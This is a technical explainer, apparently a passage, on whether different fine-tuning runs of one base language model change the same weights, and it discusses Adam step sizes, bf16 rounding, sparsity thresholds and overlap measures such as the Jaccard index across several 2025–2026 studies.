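# Do fine-tuning runs of one base model change the same parameters?

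## What the claim says and the background it needs

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model already trained on a large body of text. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, or to make a model better at mathematics or code. When several teams fine-tune the same starting model, anyone who has the resulting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can subtract the starting model's weights from each result to see which ones changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that separate reinforcement learning runs from one starting model change overlapping sets of weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with about 37% expected by chance. The overlap stayed above chance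 when the data and algorithm also differed. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across five public models derived from one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The starting model in such a comparison is the base model. It may already have been fine-tuned, as the one behind Zhu and colleagues' five models was. If $\theta^0$ is the base model's weights and $\theta^t$ is the weights after run $t$, then that run's update is $\delta^t = \theta^t - \theta^0$, which is called a task vector in some papers. The update mask is the set of weight positions that count as changed. The number format in which developers store models makes it harder to define what counts as a change.

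### Weights and where they sit

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A weight matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, and each entry in the table, called a weight, sets how much one input number counts towards one output number. A weight's address is its matrix, row and column. Training changes the number stored at an address but not the address itself, so two runs from one base model share the same addresses. Addresses don't correspond in a useful way between models trained from different random starting weights, because there is no reason for row 500 to do the same job in both.

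Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers of the same shape, each with two main parts.

The attention part moves information between tokens. Three matrices, the query, key and value projections, turn each token's vector into three new vectors. The layer compares one token's query with another token's key by a dot product, which gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the token receives the average of the value vectors, weighted by those shares:

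$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. A layer does this several times in parallel, with a separate slice of the three projections each time. Each parallel copy is an attention head. A fourth matrix, the output projection, combines what the heads produce into one vector.

The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, then works on each token separately. The classic version has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, while the models that Zhu and colleagues examine have three matrices, named up, gate and down. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors, and residual connections add each part's output back to its input.

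These pieces differ greatly in size. In a typical model of around 7 billion parameters, with vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 heads, the query projection of one layer holds about 16.8 million weights, one head's slice of it about 524,000, and a layer normalisation only a few thousand. Claims about "the same weights" and "the same heads" therefore apply at very different scales.

### How a run changes a weight

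During training, the loss measures the model's error on a batch of text as a single number. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far.

Most fine-tuning uses the optimiser from *Adam* (2014), or a close variant. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of its square, and moves the weight against the gradient by

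$$\alpha \cdot \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Multiply every gradient by a hundred and the factor cancels, so the step stays the same. A step is roughly $\alpha$ at most, whatever the size of the gradient. This has a consequence for anyone counting changed weights: a weight with a tiny but steady gradient travels about as far as a weight with a large steady one, while a weight whose gradient keeps switching sign hardly travels at all. That a weight moved is weak evidence that it mattered.

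Learning rates also differ between kinds of training. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the supervised runs on a 7-billion-parameter model use $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The reinforcement learning run in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses $10^{-6}$, and Mukherjee and colleagues use $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in two of their own experiments. The largest possible step is therefore 20 to 40 times smaller in these reinforcement learning runs, regardless of data or objective. A thousand steps at $10^{-6}$ can move a weight by at most about 0.001, and storing the weight in a 16-bit format may round away part of that change.

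### Where the training text comes from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with answers written by people or another model, and raises the probability of each token in those answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The pairs are usually fixed before training begins. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own answers during training and an automatic checker scores them, for example by comparing a final number or running the code. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

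*DeepSeekMath* describes all of these methods with one formula. Each method computes the gradient of the log-probability of some text and multiplies it by a coefficient. In SFT, the coefficient is 1 for every token. In the two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the coefficient depends on how well the answer scored and can be negative, which makes the answer less likely.

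GRPO gets its coefficient from comparison within a group. The model generates several answers to one question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0; the right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the reward contributes nothing to the update from that question. PPO estimates the expected reward with a second trained network, and GRPO does not use one (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook). Neither algorithm requires a checker. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO with a learned reward model, so that run is not strictly RLVR.

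*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies post-training methods by where the training text comes from. Training is on-policy if the current version of the model generates the text, and off-policy otherwise. SFT and DPO are normally off-policy, while PPO and GRPO are on-policy. But SFT can also be on-policy, as in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which describes runs that use the plain SFT objective on answers the model has just generated. So if SFT and reinforcement learning change different weights, the cause could be the loss, the data or the learning rate. The term "reinforcement learning" is also used loosely in this literature. Mukherjee and colleagues apply it to DPO, which generates no text during training.

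### Four readings of "a shared core"

Here, a shared core means a set of weights changed in common by fine-tuning runs of one base model, beyond the overlap that a suitable chance baseline predicts. The phrase suggests stronger conclusions than a comparison of masks of changed weights can support. Mukherjee and colleagues write that consistency across runs would suggest "a generalizable and transferable structure of the pretrained model", which is a stronger claim than overlap. The phrase can refer to at least four different claims.

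The weakest version of the claim is that fine-tuning runs change the same weights. It depends only on whether each weight changed, not on how far or in which direction it moved.

A stronger claim is that runs move those weights in the same direction. Here one treats an update as an arrow in a space with one axis per weight, and compares two arrows by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\delta^A,\delta^B) = \frac{\delta^A \cdot \delta^B}{\lVert\delta^A\rVert\,\lVert\delta^B\rVert}$$

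A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means exactly opposite.

A further claim is that the common weights are needed for what the runs taught the model. Testing this requires an intervention, because comparing finished models can't settle it. One can reset the common weights to their base values and see whether the new skill disappears, or freeze all the other weights and see whether training still works. The second test can succeed even if the common weights aren't necessary, because if two separate sets of weights could each support the skill, training either set alone would work.

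Finally, the common weights might form identifiable components, such as particular attention heads whose job researchers can describe. A mask spread thinly through every matrix could be common to all runs, and needed by all of them, without corresponding to any component. Research on circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a given task) already uses "shared core" in a different sense. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the term for whole attention heads and MLP blocks that the circuits for two tasks have in common within one model.

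### A four-weight example

A model with four weights shows how the first two claims differ. Suppose the base model is (0.500, −0.200, 0.100, 0.050), run A ends at (0.502, −0.201, 0.100, 0.050), and run B ends at (0.501, −0.198, 0.100, 0.050). In thousandths, the updates are (2, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0). Both runs changed only the first two weights, so their masks overlap completely. If each run had picked two positions at random, the expected overlap would have been 50%. Yet the dot product of the updates is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0, so the updates are at right angles.

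| Case | Update of run A | Update of run B | Changed in both | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angle | (2, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0, 0) | weights 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Opposite | (2, −1, 0, 0) | (−2, 1, 0, 0) | weights 1 and 2 | −1 |
| Small common part | (4, −2, 4, −2) | (4, 4, −2, −2) | all four | 0.1 |

In the "opposite" case the masks are again identical and the second run undoes the first.

In the "small common part" case, the directions of two runs agree for only a fraction of the update. Each run adds 1 to every weight, plus an individual change of 3 or −3 per weight, where run A adds (3, −3, 3, −3) and run B adds (3, 3, −3, −3). The squared length of each full update is 40, of which the common part (1, 1, 1, 1) supplies 4. The individual parts are at right angles to each other and to the common part, so the cosine is 4/40, or 0.1. A reader might call the runs unrelated based on the cosine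 alone, or say that they agree perfectly based on the common part alone. Comparing the masks doesn't help, because both runs changed every weight, so their overlap would be 100% even by chance.

The example can also show that fine-tuning may change a weight without needing to. Suppose that in the "right angle" case only the first weight noticeably affects the answers, and the second has a small but steady gradient. Adam would change both, so the second weight would be part of the overlap even though resetting it would have no noticeable effect on the answers.

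### Why the difference matters

The answer is useful in auditing. An auditor who suspects that someone has trained a hidden behaviour into a model can subtract the base model's parameters from that model's to see which ones changed. If nearly every fine-tuning run from that base model changes the same parameters, a change in them shows little more than that someone fine-tuned the model, and changes to other parameters might deserve more attention. The auditor would get a short list of heads or blocks to inspect only if the commonly changed parameters formed such components.

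Merging raises a different problem. To merge models is to combine several fine-tuned versions without further training, in the simplest case by adding their scaled updates to the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta^0 + \sum_t \alpha\,\delta^t$$

where $\alpha$ is now a scaling factor. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, ask whether RLVR models, whose updates touch comparatively few weights, are easier to merge. Overlap alone cannot answer that, and it could cut either way. If two runs move the same weights in the same direction, averaging keeps the change. In the "right angle" case above, the average update is (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0): run A had lowered the second weight, and the merged model has it raised. Updates that touched entirely different positions would at least not collide in this way, although weights in a network interact and the merged model could still behave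 badly.

The third use is to reduce the computation and memory that training needs. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that developers who train many similar runs, for instance to compare settings, might reuse part of the set of weights that an earlier run changed. They also suggest finding such a set with a method that needs less compute, like DPO, and reusing it in one that needs more, like PPO. Freezing the other weights could save memory, since Adam stores two running averages for every weight it trains. It would save less computation if the trainable weights are scattered through all the layers, because the gradient must still pass back through each layer. If the reused set includes only 60% of the weights the next run would have changed, the other 40% stay frozen. Whether that does any harm depends on which weights the next run needs, which the overlap figure doesn't show.

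## When a weight counts as changed

To compare the update masks of two runs, researchers need a rule for which weights count as changed, and they use different ones. The choice of rule has a large effect because most changes in a reinforcement learning run are tiny. Mukherjee and colleagues report that reinforcement learning leaves between 68.5% and 96.0% of a model's weights unchanged, a share they call the update sparsity. In an appendix, they recount several of these models with a smaller tolerance, and the sparsity of two falls by more than 20 percentage points. Masks that much larger would also overlap more by chance.

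### Rounding in bf16

Developers usually store language models in bfloat16, or bf16, which uses 16 bits for each number. One bit holds the sign. Eight bits hold the exponent, which fixes the two powers of two that the number lies between, and the last seven fix its position between them. Seven bits allow 128 positions, so the numbers that bf16 can represent are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, 1/64 apart between 2 and 4, and so on. For a weight $w$ with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$, the gap to the next representable number is

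$$\text{gap}(w) = 2^{e-7}$$

which comes to between 0.4% and 0.8% of the weight itself.

A computer rounds a number that lies between two representable numbers to the nearer one. If a weight starts on a representable number, a change smaller than half the gap to the next one is lost. Near 0.01, for example, the representable numbers include 0.00995, 0.01001 and 0.01007. Adding 0.00002 to a weight of 0.01001 gives a result that rounds back to 0.01001. Adding 0.00004 gives one that rounds up to 0.01007, so the stored change is larger than the optimiser's update.

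| Weight near | Gap | Smallest change that survives rounding | Adam steps needed | Does a change of one gap exceed 0.00001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00000048 | 0.00000024 | 1 | no |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | 2 | no |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.000031 | 11 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | 82 | yes |

The column of Adam steps assumes that the learning rate is $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and that every step moves the weight by the full learning rate in the same direction. The row for 0.01 represents a typical weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the weights of five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found median magnitudes between 0.010 and 0.018.

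Whether small steps can add up depends on the training software. In the usual setup, mixed-precision training, the optimiser keeps a master copy of every weight in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer gaps between values. The software rounds that copy to bf16 each time it runs the model. A step too small to change the bf16 value still changes the master copy, and after enough steps in one direction the bf16 value changes too. If the software keeps only bf16 weights, any step that rounding removes is lost.

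### Rules for counting

Mukherjee and colleagues compare the finished model with the base model and count weight $i$ as changed if

$$|\theta^t_i - \theta^0_i| > 10^{-5}$$

They chose the tolerance to allow for limited numerical precision, and note that PyTorch uses the same value by default when it checks gradients. For weights larger than about 0.002, the gap between adjacent bf16 values is at least 0.000015, so every stored change counts. For smaller weights the gap is below the tolerance, so the rule can miss stored changes. A weight near 0.0001 can change by twenty gaps, or about a tenth of its value, and still count as unchanged. The tolerance can therefore only overstate sparsity compared with an exact check.

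Zhu and colleagues replace the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight as unchanged if

$$|\theta^t_i - \theta^0_i| \le \eta \cdot \max(|\theta^t_i|, |\theta^0_i|), \qquad \eta = 10^{-3}$$

Two different bf16 numbers always differ by at least 0.39% of the larger one, so with a tolerance of 0.1%, a weight in practice counts as unchanged only if all 16 bits match. But for weights stored in float32, the same formula would ignore many real changes.

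Miahi and Belilovsky also test for bitwise equality, but between optimiser steps instead of between the start and end of a run. If $\bar\theta_s$ is the model after step $s$, rounded to bf16, and $d$ is the number of weights, then the sparsity over $k$ steps is

$$S_k(s) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}\left[\bar\theta_{s+k,i} = \bar\theta_{s,i}\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two values match and 0 otherwise. Their purpose was practical. In large reinforcement learning setups, some machines train the model while others generate its answers, and the second group needs fresh weights after each step. Sending only the weights whose bf16 value changed cuts the traffic by a factor of more than 100.

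Their figure of about 99% unchanged weights is for a single step, and the share unchanged in a finished model could be very different. A run could change every weight within 100 steps if each step changed a different 1%, or only 1% of the weights in total if every step changed the same ones. The measurements are much closer to the second case, at least over short stretches. Changing a new 1% at each of eight steps would leave 92% of the weights unchanged, but Miahi and Belilovsky find more than 98% unchanged over eight steps. So either the same weights change repeatedly, or many changes reverse within a few steps.

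Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 saved checkpoints from a longer run with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also scores intermediate steps of an answer. About 7% of the weights changed between one checkpoint and the next. At the end, only about 20% of the weights differed from their starting values, although 20 such intervals with no repeats would have covered the whole model. Another 8% had changed during training and returned to their starting values.

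Another kind of rule measures change against the spread of the weights in a matrix. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) counts a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.01 times the standard deviation of the base weights in its matrix. Under this rule, 0.00% of weights changed in both a full fine-tuning run of a 14-billion-parameter model and a run of a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which freezes the base weights and trains a small add-on. Verma concludes that it is a folk claim that training changes only a small subnetwork, and that the update consists of tiny shifts spread widely across the weights.

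The book is one practitioner's account of their own runs, and its table is inconsistent. It gives the overall change in the full run as 0.00101% of the size of the weights, but the corresponding figures for the attention and MLP matrices, 0.00114 and 0.00106, have no percent sign. If the percent sign is a mistake, the typical change was about a tenth of a percent, or a tenth of Verma's threshold, which would explain why no weight crossed it. When the model was allowed to reason at length before answering, its score on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 0.458 before the run to 0.222 after it, so a run can halve a test score even when no weight counts as changed. Verma recommends selecting a fixed share of the weights that moved most, for instance the top 5%, because a fixed threshold can select nothing.

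### How the figures depend on the rule

Mukherjee and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the rule affects the count. They counted the changed weights in twelve released models at four tolerances. The smallest tolerance, $10^{-8}$, is almost an exact comparison, because only weights below about 0.000002 in magnitude can change by so little.

| Released model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-5}$ | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-8}$ |
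|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7b-kto | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-DPO | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-SimPO | SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| mistral-orpo-alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |

The choice of tolerance greatly affects the measured share of changed weights for some models but not for others. Eurus-7b-kto has the smallest share of the twelve models under the $10^{-5}$ tolerance, but only the sixth smallest under the near-exact one. The shares range from 4% to 47% under the $10^{-5}$ tolerance and from 12% to 50% under the near-exact one. The paper's summary gives the trained part as 5% to 30% of the model, and deepseek-math-7b-rl has the highest share in its main table. The ORPO model, with 47% of its weights changed,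 appears only in the appendix.

The $10^{-5}$ rule misses changes of one or two gaps in small weights, and such changes would produce this pattern of large and small differences. The rule would miss the most changes in a model with many small weights and a low learning rate. The paper doesn't report the weight sizes or learning rates needed to check this.

Using an exact test, Zhu and colleagues find that RLVR leaves 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. The five public models derived from one 1.5-billion-parameter base model lie near the bottom of that range. DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained on mathematics, keeps 53.8% of its weights, and two models from a much longer training programme keep 38.4% and 36.3%. More than half the weights changed in three of the five models, so "small subnetwork" is a poor description. Because their figures are lower, Zhu and colleagues argue for re-measuring older results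 with a test suited to bf16. However, deepseek-math-7b-rl has almost the same sparsity at every tolerance, so the choice of test can't explain the whole difference, and some models did change more than others.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning holds under both rules. Mukherjee and colleagues find that SFT leaves 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues find 0.6% to 18.8%. Two of the models that Zhu and colleagues examined were trained on mathematics from the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. The SFT model left 18.8% of the base weights unchanged, and the GRPO model left 68.3%. So released RLVR models differ from released SFT models, whatever the cause.

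### Dense gradients and sparse changes

A weight that looks unchanged may still have had a gradient, because a saved bf16 file can't distinguish a weight that the optimiser never moved from one that it moved by less than half a gap. Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 70% of the parameters in the PRIME run as "untouched" throughout training, which suggests that they had no gradient, but the saved file can't confirm this.

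Miahi and Belilovsky measured gradients while training five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO on competition mathematics. They trained each model for 400 steps with four random seeds, at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. At every step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but the update left the bf16 values of about 99% of the weights unchanged. The unchanged share was above 98% at every step.

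Adam's formula connects the two figures, since even a minute gradient produces a step of about the learning rate $\alpha$ if it keeps its sign. Miahi and Belilovsky also derive how much larger a step can get. Adam's two running averages are weighted sums over past gradients $g_i$:

$$\hat m = \sum_i p_i g_i, \qquad \hat v = \sum_i q_i g_i^2$$

where the weightings $p_i$ and $q_i$ each add up to 1. Two settings, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, control how slowly the averages forget. Since $\hat v$ forgets more slowly, $q_i$ is never less than $c$ times $p_i$, and late in training $c$ is $(1-\beta_2)/(1-\beta_1)$. An average of squares is also at least the square of the average. Together these give

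$$\hat v \;\ge\; c\sum_i p_i g_i^2 \;\ge\; c\,\hat m^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |\Delta w| \;\le\; \alpha\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}$$

With PyTorch's default settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a step can be at most ten times the learning rate. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which many developers of large models use, the limit is 1.4 times. Only unusual gradients bring a step near the higher limit. Miahi and Belilovsky constructed a sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large ones, and the step peaked at 6.6 times the learning rate. They expect real steps to stay close to the learning rate or below it, but haven't measured this during training.

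A step of size $\alpha$ is then too small to change most weights larger than about $256\alpha$, which is 0.00077 at their learning rate. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in the five models are larger than that. This estimate is slightly lower than the 99% they observed, and they suggest the gap comes from gradients that keep changing sign, which produce steps smaller than $\alpha$.

Even Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, who first reported the sparsity, now attribute it to small updates that rounding suppresses rather than to missing gradients. They write in *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) that with unlimited precision the gradients would be very unlikely to be sparse.

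### Learning rate, number format and optimiser

If rounding hides small steps, larger steps should make more changes visible. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate and found that the apparent sparsity largely disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky also found lower sparsity at higher learning rates, within the narrow range where reinforcement learning is stable. Their GRPO training became unstable above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

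In Miahi and Belilovsky's training runs, per-step sparsity fell from nearly 100% to about 98% over the first 20 steps, while the learning rate rose from zero to its full value. Sparsity then recovered to between 99% and 99.5% while the learning rate stayed constant. They attribute the recovery to Adam's two averages, which respond to rising gradients at different speeds and take a while to settle. The learning rate clearly has a strong influence on sparsity, but the recovery means that it isn't the only influence.

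Finer storage should have a similar effect. Two papers, one by Zhu and colleagues and one by Miahi and Belilovsky, cite a result from *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, that sparsity mostly or entirely vanishes when training and storage both use float32. Zhu and colleagues say the model doesn't get better at its task as a result. That fits the view that the optimiser computes the extra changes even when coarser storage rounds them away, and that they make little difference to performance. Keeping a float32 master copy isn't enough to remove the sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one, rounded it to bf16 after each step, and still found more than 99.4% of weights unchanged from one step to the next.

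A different optimiser can instead increase sparsity. *Do We Need Adam?* compares AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, with no rescaling. After GRPO training of Qwen3-8B on mathematics, 91.30% of the weights were unchanged with AdamW and 99.99% with SGD, under the $10^{-5}$ rule. That leaves roughly 700 million changed weights with AdamW and fewer than a million with SGD. The two models scored about the same on six benchmarks, averaging 69.5 with AdamW and 70.0 with SGD at the longer answer length.

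To find out which part of AdamW makes the difference, the experimenters removed its two ingredients one at a time. SGD with momentum (a running average of the gradient) still left 99.99% of weights unchanged. RMSProp, which keeps the division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ but drops the running average, left 86.47% unchanged, fewer than AdamW. So the division accounts for most of the gap between SGD and AdamW. The experimenters conjecture that AdamW enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise remove. Under SGD, a weight with a tiny gradient takes a tiny step, so only weights with large gradients move far enough to survive rounding.

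SGD needed a much larger learning rate than AdamW to train at all, so the learning rate is a poor guide to sparsity unless the optimiser is the same. If a model trained with SGD can reach similar scores with only 0.01% of its weights changed by more than the tolerance, then most of the positions in an AdamW mask may be there because AdamW moves nearly every weight by a similar amount. SGD could also have changed other weights by less than the tolerance, so 0.01% is a lower bound on the share of weights that training moved.

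### Training length

Longer runs change more weights, at least with AdamW. In the PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share of unchanged weights fall during training and then begin to level off near 80%. They take DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a sign that this levelling off is general, because it trained for about 8,000 steps, more than 20 times as long as the PRIME model, and still had 86% of its weights unchanged. But the two models differ in size, method and data. Larger models tend to have a higher share of unchanged weights, and developers tend to train them with lower learning rates.

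Five models share one 1.5-billion-parameter base, so they can be compared more closely, and among them the longer runs changed more of the weights. Zhu and colleagues report that one version of this base model had more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mixed subjects. The two long-run models in their table left 36% to 38% of their weights unchanged, compared with 46% to 54% for the other three. The models' training data also differed, so run length may not explain the whole gap.

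The number of changed weights hardly grows with SGD. *Do We Need Adam?* reports that after 500 steps on a set of automatically generated tasks, 99.84% of weights were unchanged with SGD, compared with 86.69% with AdamW.

### Training text or learning rate

Mukherjee and colleagues instead think that reinforcement learning changes so few weights mainly because of the text it trains on. A model already gives a high probability to text close to its own output, which they call in-distribution data, so training on that text requires little adjustment. SFT normally uses text from elsewhere, so it has to change the model more.

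They first tested two other candidates. Many reinforcement learning setups include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (KL regularisation) and a cap on the size of the gradient. In GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sparsity was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it, so the penalty hardly matters. Then they compared kinds of text:

| Model | Training | Close to the model's own output? | Unchanged |
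|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own correct answers | yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | the same, repeated in rounds (RAFT++) | yes | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO after SFT | yes | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | no | 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7b-beta | DPO | no | 7.7% |

These figures suggest that whether an update is sparse or dense doesn't depend simply on whether the loss is reinforcement learning or supervised. SFT and DPO each appear on both the sparse and dense sides of the table.

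These comparisons don't separate the effect of the training text from that of the learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues took several of the models from other teams, and they list neither learning rates nor numbers of steps. The two most closely matched runs both start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own correct answers and found about 91% of the weights unchanged, while another team's ordinary SFT of the same model, Eurus-2-7B-SFT, left at most 15% unchanged. If that team used a learning rate twenty times higher, that alone might explain the difference. The two in-distribution SFT runs also differ from each other by 22 percentage points, which the source of the text can't explain.

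Rounding arithmetic suggests that ordinary differences in learning rate are large enough to produce the whole contrast. A weight of 0.01 has to move by 0.000031 to register. If its gradient changes sign at random, the steps mostly cancel, and the distance it travels grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the rate in Mukherjee and colleagues' own DPO and PRIME experiments, it will typically have moved by about 0.000016 and will look unchanged. After 1,000 steps on the same text at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a rate used for SFT, it will have moved by about 0.0006, twenty times the threshold.

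But the learning rate can't be the full explanation either. If the gradient kept its sign, 1,000 steps at the lower rate would move the weight by 0.0005, enough to register even on a weight of 0.1. So with a float32 master copy, a weight of ordinary size that looks unchanged after a long run can't have been pushed steadily in one direction. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that limited precision alone can't explain why the same weights stay unchanged, because the training software they discuss adds up small steps in float32. In their three-gate theory, they attribute the rest to the base model.

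Some evidence suggests that gradients are less steady in reinforcement learning than in SFT. *Do We Need Adam?* compares each new gradient with AdamW's running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT, meaning the gradient kept pointing the same way, and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, meaning each new gradient was unrelated to the average. The SFT value is surprisingly high for gradients from different batches of text, so it would be good to see it repeated on other models. If it holds up, supervised runs would change more weights even at the same learning rate.

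The training text might explain the difference, since a model that trains on its own answers gets new text at every step. Two results make this less certain. Miahi and Belilovsky generated new answers only every 32 steps, and more than 98.5% of weights still stayed the same at each step, although answers 32 steps old are still fairly close to what the model would write. In the PPO runs of *Do We Need Adam?*, the policy and the critic (PPO's second network) trained on the same generated answers with AdamW, but about 12% of the policy's weights changed, compared with about 61% of the critic's. The critic learns to predict a number and may have had a higher learning rate, but training on the model's own text was clearly not enough to keep the critic's updates sparse.

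A direct test would fine-tune one base model twice with the same loss, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps, once on its own answers and once on answers from another source. Mukherjee and colleagues' comparisons aren't controlled in this way, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. The effect of the learning rate, however, has direct experimental support.

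## How far the changed weights overlap between runs

Mukherjee et al. and Zhu et al. measure the overlap between runs in different ways, on models with very different shares of changed weights, so their published figures aren't directly comparable. On a common scale, their results are close. The correlation between the masks of two runs is about 0.26 to 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical masks. The overlap is well above chance, but the runs are far from all changing the same weights.

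### Measuring overlap

Suppose run A changes a share $p$ of all the weights, run B changes a share $q$, and a share $c$ changes in both. One-sided overlap is the share of one run's mask that also lies in the other run's mask:

$$o_A = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} = \frac{c}{p}, \qquad o_B = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|} = \frac{c}{q}$$

A pair of runs therefore has two overlaps, and they differ when the masks differ in size. If A changes 10% of the weights and B changes 50%, including all the weights that A changes, then $o_A$ is 100% and $o_B$ is 20%.

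The Jaccard index gives a single value for the pair. It divides the positions changed in both runs by the positions changed in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{c}{p+q-c}$$

In the same example it is 10/50, or 0.2. Mukherjee and colleagues use one-sided overlap, and Zhu and colleagues use the Jaccard index.

Both compare their results with a uniform chance baseline, which assumes that each run picks its positions at random, independently of the other run, and that every position is equally likely. A given weight then changes in both runs with probability $pq$, so the expected values are

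$$o_A = q, \qquad o_B = p, \qquad J = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

The overlap expected by chance for run A equals the density of run B. If B changes 37% of the model's weights, about 37% of any random selection of weights will lie in B's mask.

The Jaccard index expected by chance rises with density, from 0.005 for two masks that each include 1% of the weights to 0.43 for two that each include 60%. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained randomly chosen 1% subsets of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights and froze the rest. The average Jaccard index between their masks was 0.005031, which matches the chance level. Because they chose the masks before training, this result isn't evidence about which weights an unrestricted run would change.

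If two runs each changed a random 36.7% of a model's 8 billion weights, their overlap would almost never differ from 36.7% by more than a few thousandths of a percentage point. Any visible excess over this baseline therefore rules out uniform placement. Uniform placement was not very plausible to begin with, though, because bf16 rounding hides changes to large weights more often than changes to small ones. A baseline that allowed for this would be higher.

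### Pairs that differ in seed, data or algorithm

Mukherjee and colleagues compare three pairs of runs, using their $10^{-5}$ rule.

| What differs | Run A | Run B | Density of A, B | Overlap $o_A$ (chance) | Overlap $o_B$ (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | seed 42 | seed 123 | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Data | Tulu preference data | PRIME answers | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
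| Seed, data and algorithm | DPO | PRIME | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The first two pairs of runs start from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter assistant model already trained with SFT. Each run made one pass through its data in batches of 32 examples. For the data comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced a general mixture of preference pairs with model-written answers to mathematics problems. They matched each correct answer with a randomly chosen incorrect one, because DPO trains on pairs.

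The two runs in the seed comparison were probably DPO runs, because they changed exactly the same share of weights as the DPO run on the Tulu data. If so, the 60% figure may overstate the overlap between repeated RLVR runs. In a single pass of DPO, a new seed mainly changes the order of a fixed set of preference pairs. In RLVR, it also changes the answers that the model generates and trains on, so two runs can diverge more.

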